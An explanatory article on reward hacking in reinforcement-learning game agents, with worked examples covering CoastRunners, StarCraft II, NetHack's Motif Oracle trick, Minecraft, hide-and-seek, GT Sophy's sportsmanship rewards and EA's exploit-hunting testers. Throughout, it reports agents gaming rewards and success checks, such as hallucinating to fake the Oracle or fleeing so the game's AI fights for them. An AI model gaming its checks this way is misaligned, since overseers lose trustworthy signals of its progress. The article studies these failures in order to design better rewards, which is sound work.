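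An example with invented numbers shows why circling can be the better plan. Reinforcement learning usually counts a later reward for less than an immediate one. It multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that each step is one lap of the lagoon, that a lap earns 3 points, and that γ is 0.99. The value of circling forever is

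3 + 3 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.99² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 300

Racing earns more per step, say 5 points, but the course ends after 20 steps. Its value is

5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.99) ≈ 91

An obvious fix is to add a bonus for finishing. The boat would receive it after 20 steps, when each point is worth only about 0.82, so the bonus would have to be more than about 255 points to make racing the better plan. With a bonus of 100 points, the boat would still go in circles, even though that equals the total for all the targets on the course.

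The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ lowered to 0.9, circling is worth 30 and racing about 44, so the agent would race. But lowering γ is a weak fix, because a bonus for finishing would then have little effect on the agent's behavior.

The flaw in the reward would not matter if the targets stayed down, because the agent could then earn the lagoon's 3 points only once. Dharna and colleagues conclude that judging a reward requires looking at the environment too. With a slightly different layout, OpenAI's agent might have raced properly, and the same flaw would have gone unnoticed.

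### Damage that grows back

In the strategy game *StarCraft II* (2010), players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other. A match can last an hour, and an agent rewarded only for winning gets no feedback until it ends. The paper *StarCraft II* (2017), which presented the game as a challenge for reinforcement learning, calls the result of the match "the real reward that we care about". It also describes a running score that adds up a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings.

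*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) breaks StarCraft II into small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also gives points for damaging and killing enemies. Researchers call this practice of giving extra points for progress "reward shaping."

The Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that an attacker has to use up a unit's shield before its health falls, and that the shield recharges once the unit has been out of combat for a while. The reward counted damage to shields as well as to health. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shield recover and damaging it again when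 they could have finished the unit off.

Suppose an enemy has 50 points of shield and 100 of health, and the agents earn 1 point for each point of damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for winning. Killing it straight away earns 150 + 10 + 200 = 360. Letting the shield recharge ten times, and destroying it again each time, adds 500, for a total of 860. A bigger bonus for winning may not fix this, because the agents can collect the shield points first and the bonus afterwards. It helps only if later rewards count for so much less that the agents lose more by waiting than they gain from another round of shield damage.

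### Shaping that pays for nothing twice

This kind of failure is older than the benchmark. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving toward the goal but didn't punish it for moving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer whose rewards for reaching the ball add up to more than its rewards for scoring.

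In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) simplifies the bicycle's task to moving along a row of positions with the goal at one end. Every move loses 1 point, and a move toward the goal earns an extra 3. Moving forward once and back once therefore gains 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to avoid this. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, that says how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

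F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains points when it reaches a better state and loses them when it falls back. In Klassen's example, with no discounting and potentials that rise by 3 at each position, a move forward still earns 2 points but a move back now loses 4. The round trip loses 2 points, the same as it would without shaping.

The same method removes the profit from recharging shields. Let Φ be the amount of damage the Protoss unit is carrying at the moment, so that it is 0 when the unit is intact and 50 when the shield is gone. With γ at 0.99, and with each stage of the cycle treated as a single step, the agents receive:

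| Step | Φ before | Φ after | F | F, discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents strip the shield | 0 | 50 | 0.99 × 50 − 0 = 49.5 | 49.5 |
| The shield recharges | 50 | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 50 = −50 | 0.99 × −50 = −49.5 |

The agents get no net reward from the cycle, however often they repeat it. The original reward function gave 50 for the first step and subtracted nothing for the second. It rewarded damage each time it happened, whereas the potential depends on the enemy's current condition.

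The potentials of intermediate states always cancel in this way. Over a path of T steps, the shaping rewards add up to γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), whatever the route between them. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 whenever a battle ends, every way of fighting it receives the same total from shaping. The agents still learn faster, because a good shot earns a reward at once, before the battle is decided.

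Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping doesn't change which policies are best. In the proof, which Klassen works through, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

Choosing a potential still takes some knowledge of the game. The ideal potential is the true long-run value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. One of Klassen's examples is a grid where a move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. A reasonable estimate of a state's value there is the negative of its distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

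The guarantee also covers only the extra reward, so if the best policy under the original reward is the wrong one, shaping preserves it. Potential-based shaping could not have fixed the problem in *CoastRunners*, because the game's own score already favoured staying in the lagoon.

### Winning by leaving the battlefield

The other *StarCraft II* exploit also shows this limit. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments, which used no shaping. The rewards were going up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had run outside the area where the training software controlled them. Control then passed back to the game's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", and it fought the battles for them.

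Dharna and colleagues present this as happening after the team had patched the shield exploit, but Foerster's own account, which they quote, places it in the first experiments. Foerster's order matters because it rules out badly designed reward shaping as the cause. Without shaping, the reward matched what the researchers cared about, and the agents' side did win. The researchers had also wanted the agents to do the fighting, but they hadn't written that down.

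A better reward for winning would not have removed this exploit. Potential-based shaping might even have helped the agents find it sooner, because running away was already among the best policies. The team instead changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. This constraint is like the walls around the dwarf's cage in *Dungeon Keeper 2*.

### Camping in NetHack

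*NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987, is much harder to win. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of about 50 levels and carry it back up. If the character dies, the player has to start again in a new dungeon. According to *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023), about 0.96 percent of the games on one public server in January 2024 were won. A beginner agent would almost never be rewarded for winning, so researchers usually train on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and reaching deeper levels.

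*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the order. Many teams prioritised raising it over going deeper into the dungeon, and some deliberately kept their characters on the top levels.

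Using the median encouraged this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a character who camps near the entrance always scores 5,000, while one who descends scores 1,000 in 60 percent of games and 30,000 in the other 40 percent. Descending has a mean of 12,600 but a median of 1,000, so camping wins. Characters in the contest also came in different roles, and the weak ones pulled the median down. Staying near the top protected them from dangerous monsters, though many then starved, since food runs out for a character who doesn't explore. Some entries deliberately ended a game once it passed a certain score, which saved time for other games.

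The top three places went to handwritten programs, so it is misleading to say that these agents "learned" to camp, as Dharna and colleagues write of many high-scoring agents. The programmers of the winner, AutoAscend, chose that strategy. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes it as staying on the first level until the character reaches experience level 8 and then descending quickly. In a sample of more than 3,000 games, *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) found that AutoAscend either did this or spent a very large number of turns on the first level and never went much further.

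Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues did train an agent on the score, for their 2023 paper *Motif*. It rushed downstairs, collecting points for new levels and gold, until it was killed by monsters it was too weak to fight. It also killed its pet in 99.4 percent of games. A *NetHack* character starts with a kitten or little dog that helps it fight, but killing the pet earns points, and a living pet kills monsters that the agent could have scored points for killing.

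The same score thus produced opposite faults, camping in the contest and reckless diving in training. Even among very good games, it is a poor guide to winning. Hambro and colleagues give 12,200 as the lowest score with which a player can ascend (win the game), while the average in a sample of 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million. One in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries, a strong type of character, scored more than 30,000 but died or stopped far short of winning. The score ranks those failures above the lowest-scoring possible win, and this kind of reversal makes a proxy hackable.

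The organisers suggested that future contests reward achievements along the way. More recent work keeps the score as the reward but also reports a separate measure. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player who got as far as the agent has is to ascend. A character at its starting level on the first floor counts as 0 percent and a winner as 100. An agent trained directly on this measure might well learn to dive again, because a weak character on a deep level is much less likely to win than the people who usually get there. When an agent is trained on something else, the measure can show whether its score is rising without any progress toward winning.

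### The Oracle that wasn't there

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) wanted to give agents common sense about *NetHack*. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of messages from the game, such as "You find a hidden door" and "It's solid stone", and asked which was the better sign of progress. They used its answers to train a second reward, which they used either alone or added to the game's own reward. An agent trained on this second reward alone got a higher score than one trained on the score itself. It also lived longer and killed its pet only about a third of the time.

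In one of their tests, the agent earned 50 points for standing next to the Oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without copying human experts. With the two rewards combined, the agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time, or 40 percent in Dharna and colleagues' later account. But the researchers inspected its games and found that it almost never left the first level.

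The agent had learned to wait, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures, so the agent then stood peacefully beside another monster until that monster looked like the Oracle. The success check tested only for the Oracle's symbol in a neighbouring square, so it recorded the task as complete.

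An experienced player doubted this story when Pierluca D'Oro told it in a blog post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. The player pointed out that the game has about 385 types of monster, so the agent would need to stand next to one for some 137 turns to have even a 30 percent chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character wouldn't survive that. The paper's other lead author investigated and found a further trick that the team had missed when it first described the exploit. Pressing Enter changes the hallucination without letting any game time pass, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. By the player's figures, about 885 presses would give a 90 percent chance of success.

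Agents trained only on the task's own reward never found this loophole, although it had been there the whole time. They would have had to survive long enough to meet the mold, beat it, eat it and then refrain from attacking the next monster, and they were too weak to do all of that by chance. Their failure to find the loophole therefore wasn't evidence that the task was sound.

The exploit depended on the wording of the request to the language model as well as on the agent's skill. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the request with little change in meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. They call the failure "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own and only the combination produced the exploit. "Acceptable" is generous for the Oracle's reward, since an agent trained on it alone was harmless mainly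 because it achieved nothing.

The task was easy to fix once somebody had watched the games. In the new version, finding the Oracle counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. The agent could still do this, but less often, and the drop gives some idea of how much of its original success rate came from hallucinating.

Greater skill can also lead an agent to abandon an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that learned *Minecraft* from videos of human players and then from rewards for making useful items. By clicking on an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, it could make the item appear without crafting it. The item was useless but still earned the reward. An agent that relied on this trick never obtained a working table on which to build better tools. Another version, which had trained on the opening minutes of human games, learned to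 craft properly and went on to earn much larger rewards for mining, so it had little to gain from fake items. The hallucinating agent in *NetHack* had no such reason to stop, because the Oracle task gave no extra reward for finding the real one.

### When the opponent keeps training too

The boat in *CoastRunners* could stay in its lagoon indefinitely because nothing in the game ever reduced the points it could earn there. In the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, each team's success was the other team's loss, so no trick kept earning rewards for long. After the researchers had enclosed the field with a wall to stop hiders running away, the hiders learned to block the entrances to rooms with boxes. The seekers responded by using ramps to climb over the walls, and later by surfing on boxes. The hiders found their own exploit by pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right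 angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

Fixing the edge of the field did not fix faults in the simulated physics, which the agents found only after they had mastered the ordinary strategies. Removing one exploit therefore tells a designer little about how many are left. Competition makes agents search more thoroughly, but it does not guarantee that they play as intended. In PAIRED, a system that trains two agents on levels made by a third, the level-maker appeared to favour one of the two.

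This gives developers a reason to keep testing after a repair, and to test with stronger agents than before. The *NetHack* task had passed every test with weak agents, and the first version of hide-and-seek presumably also looked sound until someone trained hiders in it for long enough.

### A hint to people, a goal to an agent

OpenAI describes the aim of *CoastRunners*, "as understood by most humans", as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the others. People know this from seeing races and playing other games in which the first across the line wins, not from the score. They can read the points as advice about how to race, such as which line to take through a bend. An agent that starts from nothing has only the points to learn the aim from, and its training reinforces only behaviour that earns them.

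To supply the missing knowledge, OpenAI suggested having an agent imitate human players, asking people to judge its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer what such games usually reward. OpenAI acknowledged that the last approach can teach the wrong lesson. An agent that has driven in many games with only a small penalty for leaving the road may conclude that leaving the road is never very serious. Other designers have written more of the unstated rules into the reward, as the team behind a later racing AI for *Gran Turismo* did with penalties.

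People farm points too, so they differ less from agents than it seems. The *NetHack* contestants knew that the aim was to ascend, and the rules ranked ascensions first. But ascending was out of reach and money was at stake, so they wrote programs that stayed near the entrance. *Civilization* players who covered the map in tiny cities also knew that they were spoiling their own game. Training an agent to imitate people wouldn't help in such cases, since an agent that copied AutoAscend would also learn to stay near the entrance.

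Other players ignore the score, and Hambro and colleagues mention NetHack experts who try to ascend with as few points as possible. That makes sense only to someone who distinguishes the game's aim from its score. People seem to be able to treat a score as a hint, a goal or something to avoid, depending on what they expect to get from the game. Someone playing CoastRunners for fun has little reason to circle a lagoon all afternoon, though someone paid by the point might do it.

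We can't tell from OpenAI's comparison how much of the difference comes from understanding. Its human players scored less than the agent, perhaps because they were trying to win the race, or because they never noticed that three targets in a lagoon kept reappearing. A fair test would be to show people the lagoon, pay half of them for points and half for finishing the race, and see which of them keep circling to hit the targets.

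Even if the paid players circled as steadily as the boat, they could, unlike the boat, say that they were no longer racing. The *NetHack* teams described their own strategies openly. Foerster's team, by contrast, had only a rising reward to go by, and it looked just like progress until somebody watched the battles.

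## Gran Turismo: teaching a racing AI rules that were never fully written down

A racing driver has to beat the other cars without ramming them off the track. Sony AI had to put both requirements into a numerical reward when it trained Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent for the realistic driving game *Gran Turismo Sport*. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues describe how they did it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022).

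Within a day or two of training, the agent was lapping faster than 95 percent of the human players in a reference set. Teaching it sportsmanship took much longer, and Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Gran Turismo's website that the whole team had underestimated that task.

### Why no formula settles a collision

Human judges called stewards review incidents during a race and decide which drivers, if any, to penalise. A penalised car must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. Stewards accept a little accidental contact and consider the context, including how the contact immediately affected the cars. They might let a nudge go unpunished if nobody loses a place, but the same nudge at the entry to a bend can spin a rival off the road.

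The agent received data from the game on whether two cars had touched, but not on who deserved a penalty. Alisa Devlic, a researcher on the project, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* that the team had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from.

The team tried to write formulas that assigned blame for each collision. As the formulas became more accurate, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. Wurman and colleagues don't explain why, but one likely reason is that an agent isn't penalized for contact that doesn't count as its fault under the formula. If the car behind is always held at fault, for example, an agent can cut in front of a rival and brake without penalty.

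For the final races, the team penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for the kinds that stewards would probably punish. This is unfair when another car hits the agent, but it leaves no unpenalised contact to exploit.

One of the journal's referees thought the paper overemphasized etiquette, because the solution seemed to be to forbid certain collisions. In the *Peer Review File*, the team replied that some collisions are acceptable, that the criteria depend on context, and that etiquette was one of the hardest things to quantify. The referee was right that the reward reduces etiquette to collisions, but it uses them only as a proxy for the stewards' opinion, which nobody had managed to write down.

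### What each part of the reward was for

The software calculated the reward ten times a second as a weighted sum of several terms. The main term was progress, the number of metres the car had advanced along the centre line of the track. A more traditional choice is a fixed penalty for every step, so that a faster lap receives a smaller total penalty. In the team's early experiments, an agent trained that way never learned to complete the track, presumably because a beginner receives the same penalty whether it drives well or badly.

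A car can also advance along the centre line by cutting across the inside of a bend. The agent therefore received no reward for progress while it was off course. It also received a penalty equal to its time off course multiplied by the square of its speed, so a second on the grass at 200 km/h was penalized four times as heavily as a second at 100 km/h. Without this penalty, agents stayed within the boundaries on 90 percent of laps instead of 98 percent, and took 115.07 seconds a lap instead of 114.47.

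On the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the Le Mans 24-hour race, cars go so fast that squaring their speed produced enormous penalties, so the team used the unsquared speed. It then doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes, tight sequences of bends that are difficult to drive and easy to cut.

The team also penalised the agent for hitting walls and, except at Sarthe, for letting its tyres slide. The published experiments don't include an agent trained without either penalty, so it is hard to tell how much the penalties mattered or what effect the wrong weights would have had.

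An agent with only these terms had little reason to win. It learned to follow a fast enough rival, which earned plenty of reward for progress without risking a crash. The team added a passing bonus for every metre the agent gained on a nearby car, and an equal penalty for every metre the other car gained back. Without the penalty, the agent could have dropped back and passed the same car repeatedly, much as the boat in *CoastRunners* kept returning to its three targets. The penalty also gave the agent a reason to defend its position. The team switched the bonus off in Sarthe's first and last chicanes so that the agent could not earn it by cutting a corner there.

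Three terms dealt with contact. The first penalized any collision. The second penalized running into the car ahead, in proportion to the square of the speed difference, because bumps from behind were a common way to make a rival lose control. The third applied only at Sarthe and penalized "unsporting" collisions, which meant rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, or colliding in a bend unless a rival had hit the agent from behind.

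### Too aggressive or too timid

An example with invented numbers shows why the collision penalty was hard to set. Suppose the agent can gain 10 points by passing a car cleanly, with a 20 percent chance of contact, or 10 points by forcing its way through, with a 60 percent chance. It may also find a rival alongside. Holding its line is then worth 3 points more than moving over, with a 5 percent chance of contact. The agent's expected gain is the number of points minus the chance of contact times the penalty:

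| Manoeuvre | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | 8 | 6 | −10 |
| Forced pass | 4 | −2 | −50 |
| Holding its line | 2.5 | 2 | −2 |

With a penalty of 10, a forced pass still gains the agent more reward than it loses, so the agent forces its way past whenever it has no room for a clean pass. With 20, it passes only when it can do so cleanly, and otherwise holds its line. With 100, it never passes and moves aside for any car that comes near. The team saw both extremes. When the team penalised collisions too strongly, the agent became "afraid to pass" and gave up its line to get out of the way. When the team removed parts of the collision penalties, the agent became notably more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers rejected every such version as unsportsmanlike.

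At Sarthe, simply raising the penalty for any collision made the agent very timid. If the speeds there raise the chance of light contact in a clean pass to 60 percent, the same as in a forced pass, a single penalty can't separate the two. A base penalty of 10 plus another 10 for unsporting contact can. If a pass is worth 10 before penalties, a clean pass is worth 10 − 6 = 4 on average and a forced pass 10 − 12 = −2. The unsporting penalty relies on a formula for blame, like the ones that had failed, but the base penalty applies regardless of fault, so the agent is still penalized for unsporting contact that the formula misses.

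The agent's sportsmanship also depended on the opponents it trained against. With the same reward, an agent that trained only against the game's relatively slow built-in AI became too aggressive, and one that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Training against copies of itself didn't prepare it for people either. A human may brake a fraction of a second earlier for a difficult corner than the agent would, and an agent that hasn't learned to allow for this hits the car in front and gets the penalty. The team ended up training the agent against a mixture of older agents and the built-in AI.

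### The matches of July and October 2021

Wurman told Digital Trends that the team found its agent was too aggressive two weeks before the first match. According to Sony AI, the team redesigned the reward, trained new agents and tested them in a single week.

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced against four of the best Japanese players on three tracks. Each race awarded points, from 10 for first place to 1 for eighth, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. The humans won 86–70 despite the agent's speed. Three of the world's top drivers had tried and failed to beat its lap times that same day.

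The agent was now timid around other cars. At Sarthe, it once slowed down and moved over to let Tomoaki Yamanaka pass. The team had probably overcorrected in its rush to make the agent less aggressive, though it does not make that connection itself. The agent also started races badly and struggled to catch cars 50 to 70 metres ahead.

For the rematch, the team used a larger neural network, stronger training opponents and slightly different rewards. It also adjusted the practice scenarios to target the weaknesses it had seen. A retired *Gran Turismo* competitor had helped choose such scenarios, because some situations are too rare to learn from ordinary races. For example, a chance to overtake from a rival's slipstream on a long straight may not come up at all in a race.

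GT Sophy won the 21 October rematch 104–52, taking first and second place in all three races. One rematch is a small sample, but the October agents also consistently beat the July ones in the team's own tests. At Sarthe, GT Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

It was also still poor at strategy. It passed at the first opportunity on a straight, even if that left the rival enough room to pass it back. It fought to overtake drivers who were about to serve a penalty, when a person might have waited for them to slow down. J. Christian Gerdes, a referee who works on automated race cars, had blamed similar behaviour in July on a passing reward with a short horizon. The published settings fit his explanation, because they gave almost no weight to rewards a lap away. The discount factor was 0.9896 per tenth of a second,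 so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 35 percent of its value and one thirty seconds away for about 4 percent.

### How people chose the final agent

Even after the agent stopped improving overall, it kept getting slightly better at one skill and slightly worse at another from one saved version to the next. Training therefore produced no single best agent, and the team had thousands of versions to choose from.

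Software first discarded agents with poor combinations of lap time, collisions and time off course. The rest went through tests such as race starts and slipstream passes. A committee then studied the rankings, plots and videos and picked a few agents that seemed competitive and well behaved. Those agents raced each other, the committee chose again, and the finalists raced against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes *Gran Turismo*. The drivers' subjective reports counted towards the final decision.

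The start at Sarthe was so chaotic that the team used two versions of GT Sophy for that race. The first was one that the test drivers found acceptable in a crowd, and a more competitive one took over after 2,100 metres. Even so, the leading GT Sophy car collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, then recovered and won.

Another referee objected that human expertise had entered the project almost everywhere, from the reward to the choice of the final version, which fits poorly with the idea of an agent that learns from its environment alone. Wurman and colleagues replied that this was one of the lessons of the work, and argued that AI systems that deal closely with people and have to respect social norms will need human involvement.

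Leaving the final judgement to people also made that judgement harder for the agent to exploit. The agent trained against the formulas for blame millions of times and could find any behavior they failed to penalize, whereas the team used the test drivers' opinions only to select a version or revise the reward.

### From champion to ordinary opponent

An agent that beats champions is a bad opponent for most players. Soren Johnson explained why when he distinguished "good" AI from "fun" AI in *Civilization*. For a fairer test of GT Sophy's overtaking, Gerdes had suggested racing people against earlier versions whose lap times were similar to theirs. Slower versions would also give ordinary players a chance, though a half-trained agent may be clumsier around other cars.

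GT Sophy is now part of *Gran Turismo 7*, the next game in the series. Sony AI (2025) announced that version 2.1 would be available from 27 March 2025 in Custom Race, where players set up their own races. Wurman described the aim as an agent that "enriches player experiences and inspires them to improve their racing skills", which is harder to measure than winning.

The next version, GT Sophy 3.0, was for players who wanted harder races. It was released on 4 December 2025 in the Power Pack, a $29.99 addition for the PlayStation 5 with 50 new races, some of them 24 hours long. PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC coming December 4* advertised it to "racing purists" and promised fierce competition. Motor1's *Gran Turismo 7 Is Getting One of Its Biggest Updates Ever* (2025) reported that the new AI was exclusive to the paid pack. By the end of 2025, Sony was adapting the agent to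 its audience partly by offering different versions in different parts of the game.

In September 2026 the series' creator announced a free update in two parts, for October and December. *Gran Turismo 7 Spec IV update launching in two parts* (Yamauchi, 2026) describes a Family Mode for players with different levels of driving experience but does not mention GT Sophy.

Later research on faster agents has not automatically produced cleaner driving. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) presents an agent that relies on images of the race, whereas GT Sophy receives exact positions. The agent matched or beat GT Sophy's results, but at Sarthe it spent more time in contact with other cars than either GT Sophy or a human champion did.

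### Letting a language model set the weights

Experts need a long time to adjust these weights, and a studio may have to start again whenever it changes a track or a car. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) had a language model adjust the weights for a simpler racing game.

The reward had four terms, covering speed, leaving the road, position across the road and alignment with the track. The researchers told OpenAI's model o3 that they wanted a car to drive as fast as possible without leaving the track, and asked it to set a weight for each term. They trained five agents with those weights, had each attempt 50 laps, then gave o3 a written summary of the results and asked it for new weights. They repeated this for five rounds of feedback. A human expert did the same task with the same kind of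 summary, and neither the expert nor o3 could watch the cars.

The expert mostly changed one number, the penalty for leaving the road. The results trace the trade-off that GT Sophy's designers had faced:

| Expert's off-road penalty | Completed laps | Left the road | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with no reward for alignment | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 66% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
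| 20 | 86.8% | 11.2% | 2% |
| 50 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| 100 | 26% | 22% | 52% |

Doubling the penalty from 50 to 100 caused most agents to complete far fewer laps. Only one set of results for the five agents fits the published average and spread: one completed all 50 laps, another completed 15, and the other three completed none. With a penalty of 50, even the worst of the five completed 36. A developer who trains only one agent could therefore fail to notice that the penalty is too high.

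The language model's first attempt had a success rate of 12.4 percent, and one round of feedback raised that to 73.6 percent. The expert had reached only 13.6 percent at that point. The model then improved slowly and finished at 80.4 percent, about 13 points below the expert's best. Its cars also left the road more than twice as often as the expert's best ones, though their successful laps took almost the same time. The model beat the expert in the last round, but a studio would keep the expert's best weights from an earlier round.

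The model could only adjust terms that somebody had already written, and none of the four concerned other cars. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) instead asked a language model to write entire reward functions for *Gran Turismo 7* from a one-sentence instruction to win races while obeying the usual rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". In each round, they trained agents on several of these functions, a second model chose the best agent from videos and driving data, and one of the researchers commented on that agent.

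The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times. All ten final agents kept their collisions and time off course within limits based on GT Sophy's driving, and three had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a researcher, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits.

Those limits are themselves a proxy for sportsmanship. Ma and colleagues counted the time an agent spent touching other cars and, after noticing that some agents took illegal shortcuts, also counted the time it spent off course. An agent that keeps to the road but crowds a rival off it without contact would stay within both limits. Human experts usually still judge the agents that go into the released game.

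## NHL 26: searching for exploits with a trained opponent

Sony AI had to keep GT Sophy from exploiting gaps in its reward. A studio can use the same tendency to find gaps in its own game, by rewarding an agent for winning and then looking at how it wins. Electronic Arts (EA) did this with the goalie in its ice hockey game *EA SPORTS NHL 26*. The goalie's AI is supposed to make scoring hard, and an exploit here is a way of scoring that works repeatedly because of a weakness in that AI.

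Studios normally find such weaknesses by playtesting, in which people or software play an unfinished game to look for problems. Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing*, estimate that testing the 601 features of the shooter *Battlefield V* by hand would take about half a million hours, or some 300 working years. Scripted bots do part of this testing, but EA's research group points out that a change to the game can break a test, and somebody then has to build a new one.

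### From button sequences to curious agents

EA was involved in automated searches for exploits by the mid-2000s, starting with football. In *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games*, Chan, Denzinger and colleagues evolved sequences of button presses that scored from the kick-off in *FIFA 99* without losing the ball. Their program flagged sequences that scored in all ten trial runs, but some of these failed when rerun, so the team repeated each one 100 times and kept those that scored at least 80 times. About 100 sequences passed.

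*Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis by Machine Learning* (Southey, Xiao and colleagues, 2005) describes software that tried corner kicks to many spots on the same game's pitch and summarised the results as simple rules. A kick into a large area around one goalpost had more than a 40 percent chance of producing a goal, because a nearby defender ran away from the ball. EA's Vancouver studio adopted the software for developing later *FIFA* games.

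Reinforcement learning let the software react to the game as it played. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues built a small level in which one wall had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. A scripted bot that followed its navigation mesh never discovered this, but an agent rewarded for approaching a series of goals learned to walk through the wall. In another level, the team marked where agents were when their time ran out, and the marks revealed all five places where a player would get stuck. A person who sees a wall may never try to walk through it, and the team argues that it helps for a tester not to know how people are meant to play.

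Those agents had somewhere to go. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead rewarded agents for going where few had been. A place counted as new if it was more than 5 metres from every place already on record, and the reward for reaching a place that agents had visited N times was

R = 0.5 × (1 − N ÷ 500)

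The 250th visit was therefore worth 0.25, and the 500th was worth nothing. Running 320 agents at once, the team covered about 90 percent of a 500-by-500-metre map in around 24 hours. The agents found flaws the researchers had planted and others they hadn't, including a gap between two objects where an agent got stuck until the physics engine threw it into the sky.

According to *CA2* (2026), a more recent paper on automated testing, most earlier work in the field aimed at this kind of coverage. Coverage is suited to finding holes in walls, but not weaknesses in a goalie. An agent could visit every square metre of the ice without learning to score, and an exploit may need a precise series of moves that only an agent trying hard to score would learn.

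Moving such agents into production was also difficult. Gillberg and colleagues used them to fly helicopters in *Battlefield 2042* and to steer through zero gravity in *Dead Space*. The developers kept changing how the helicopters flew, which is one reason the team advises training on a stable copy of the game and expecting to retrain later. The team could run 250 agents at once in *Battlefield*, a multiplayer game, but only seven in the single-player *Dead Space*. When the team sped up the simulation, parked helicopters fell through the ground. Most game developers also lacked the expertise to write a good reward, and it was hard to tell why an agent got stuck.

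### One forward against one goalie

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tried to give *NHL 26* testers a tool they could use without that expertise. They wanted to reduce the work of retesting the goalie after every change to the game, so they trained an agent to control a forward who starts near the centre line with only the goalie to beat.

The agent uses controls that a person would have on a gamepad. One thumbstick controls skating, the other moves the hockey stick, and five buttons perform dekes, feints that draw the goalie out of position. The agent receives the position, speed and orientation of the puck, the net and the goalie relative to itself, and its last eight actions.

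Two limits keep the agent's play within what a human could do. It can act only once every five frames, and the software smooths its controller stick movements with a factor of 0.2. If that factor has its usual meaning, each new stick position is 20 percent the position the agent requested and 80 percent the previous position. A flick from the centre to the edge would then cover 20 percent of the distance after one step, 36 percent after two and 67 percent after five.

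Without such limits, the search could return goals that depend on inhuman reflexes, and developers would waste time defending against them. Southey and colleagues had likewise reasoned that if every corner kick from a single pixel scored, it would hardly matter, because no player could hit that pixel reliably. Even with the limits, people may not be able to copy the agent, which knows exact distances and can practise one approach thousands of times. Chan and colleagues found that people had trouble repeating their scoring sequences with good enough timing.

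The agent earns a reward for every goal. To speed up learning, it also earns rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for each shot. The shot reward depends on the game's own estimate of the chance of scoring. This may bias the search slightly towards shots with high estimates, while an exploit could be a shot whose estimate is too low.

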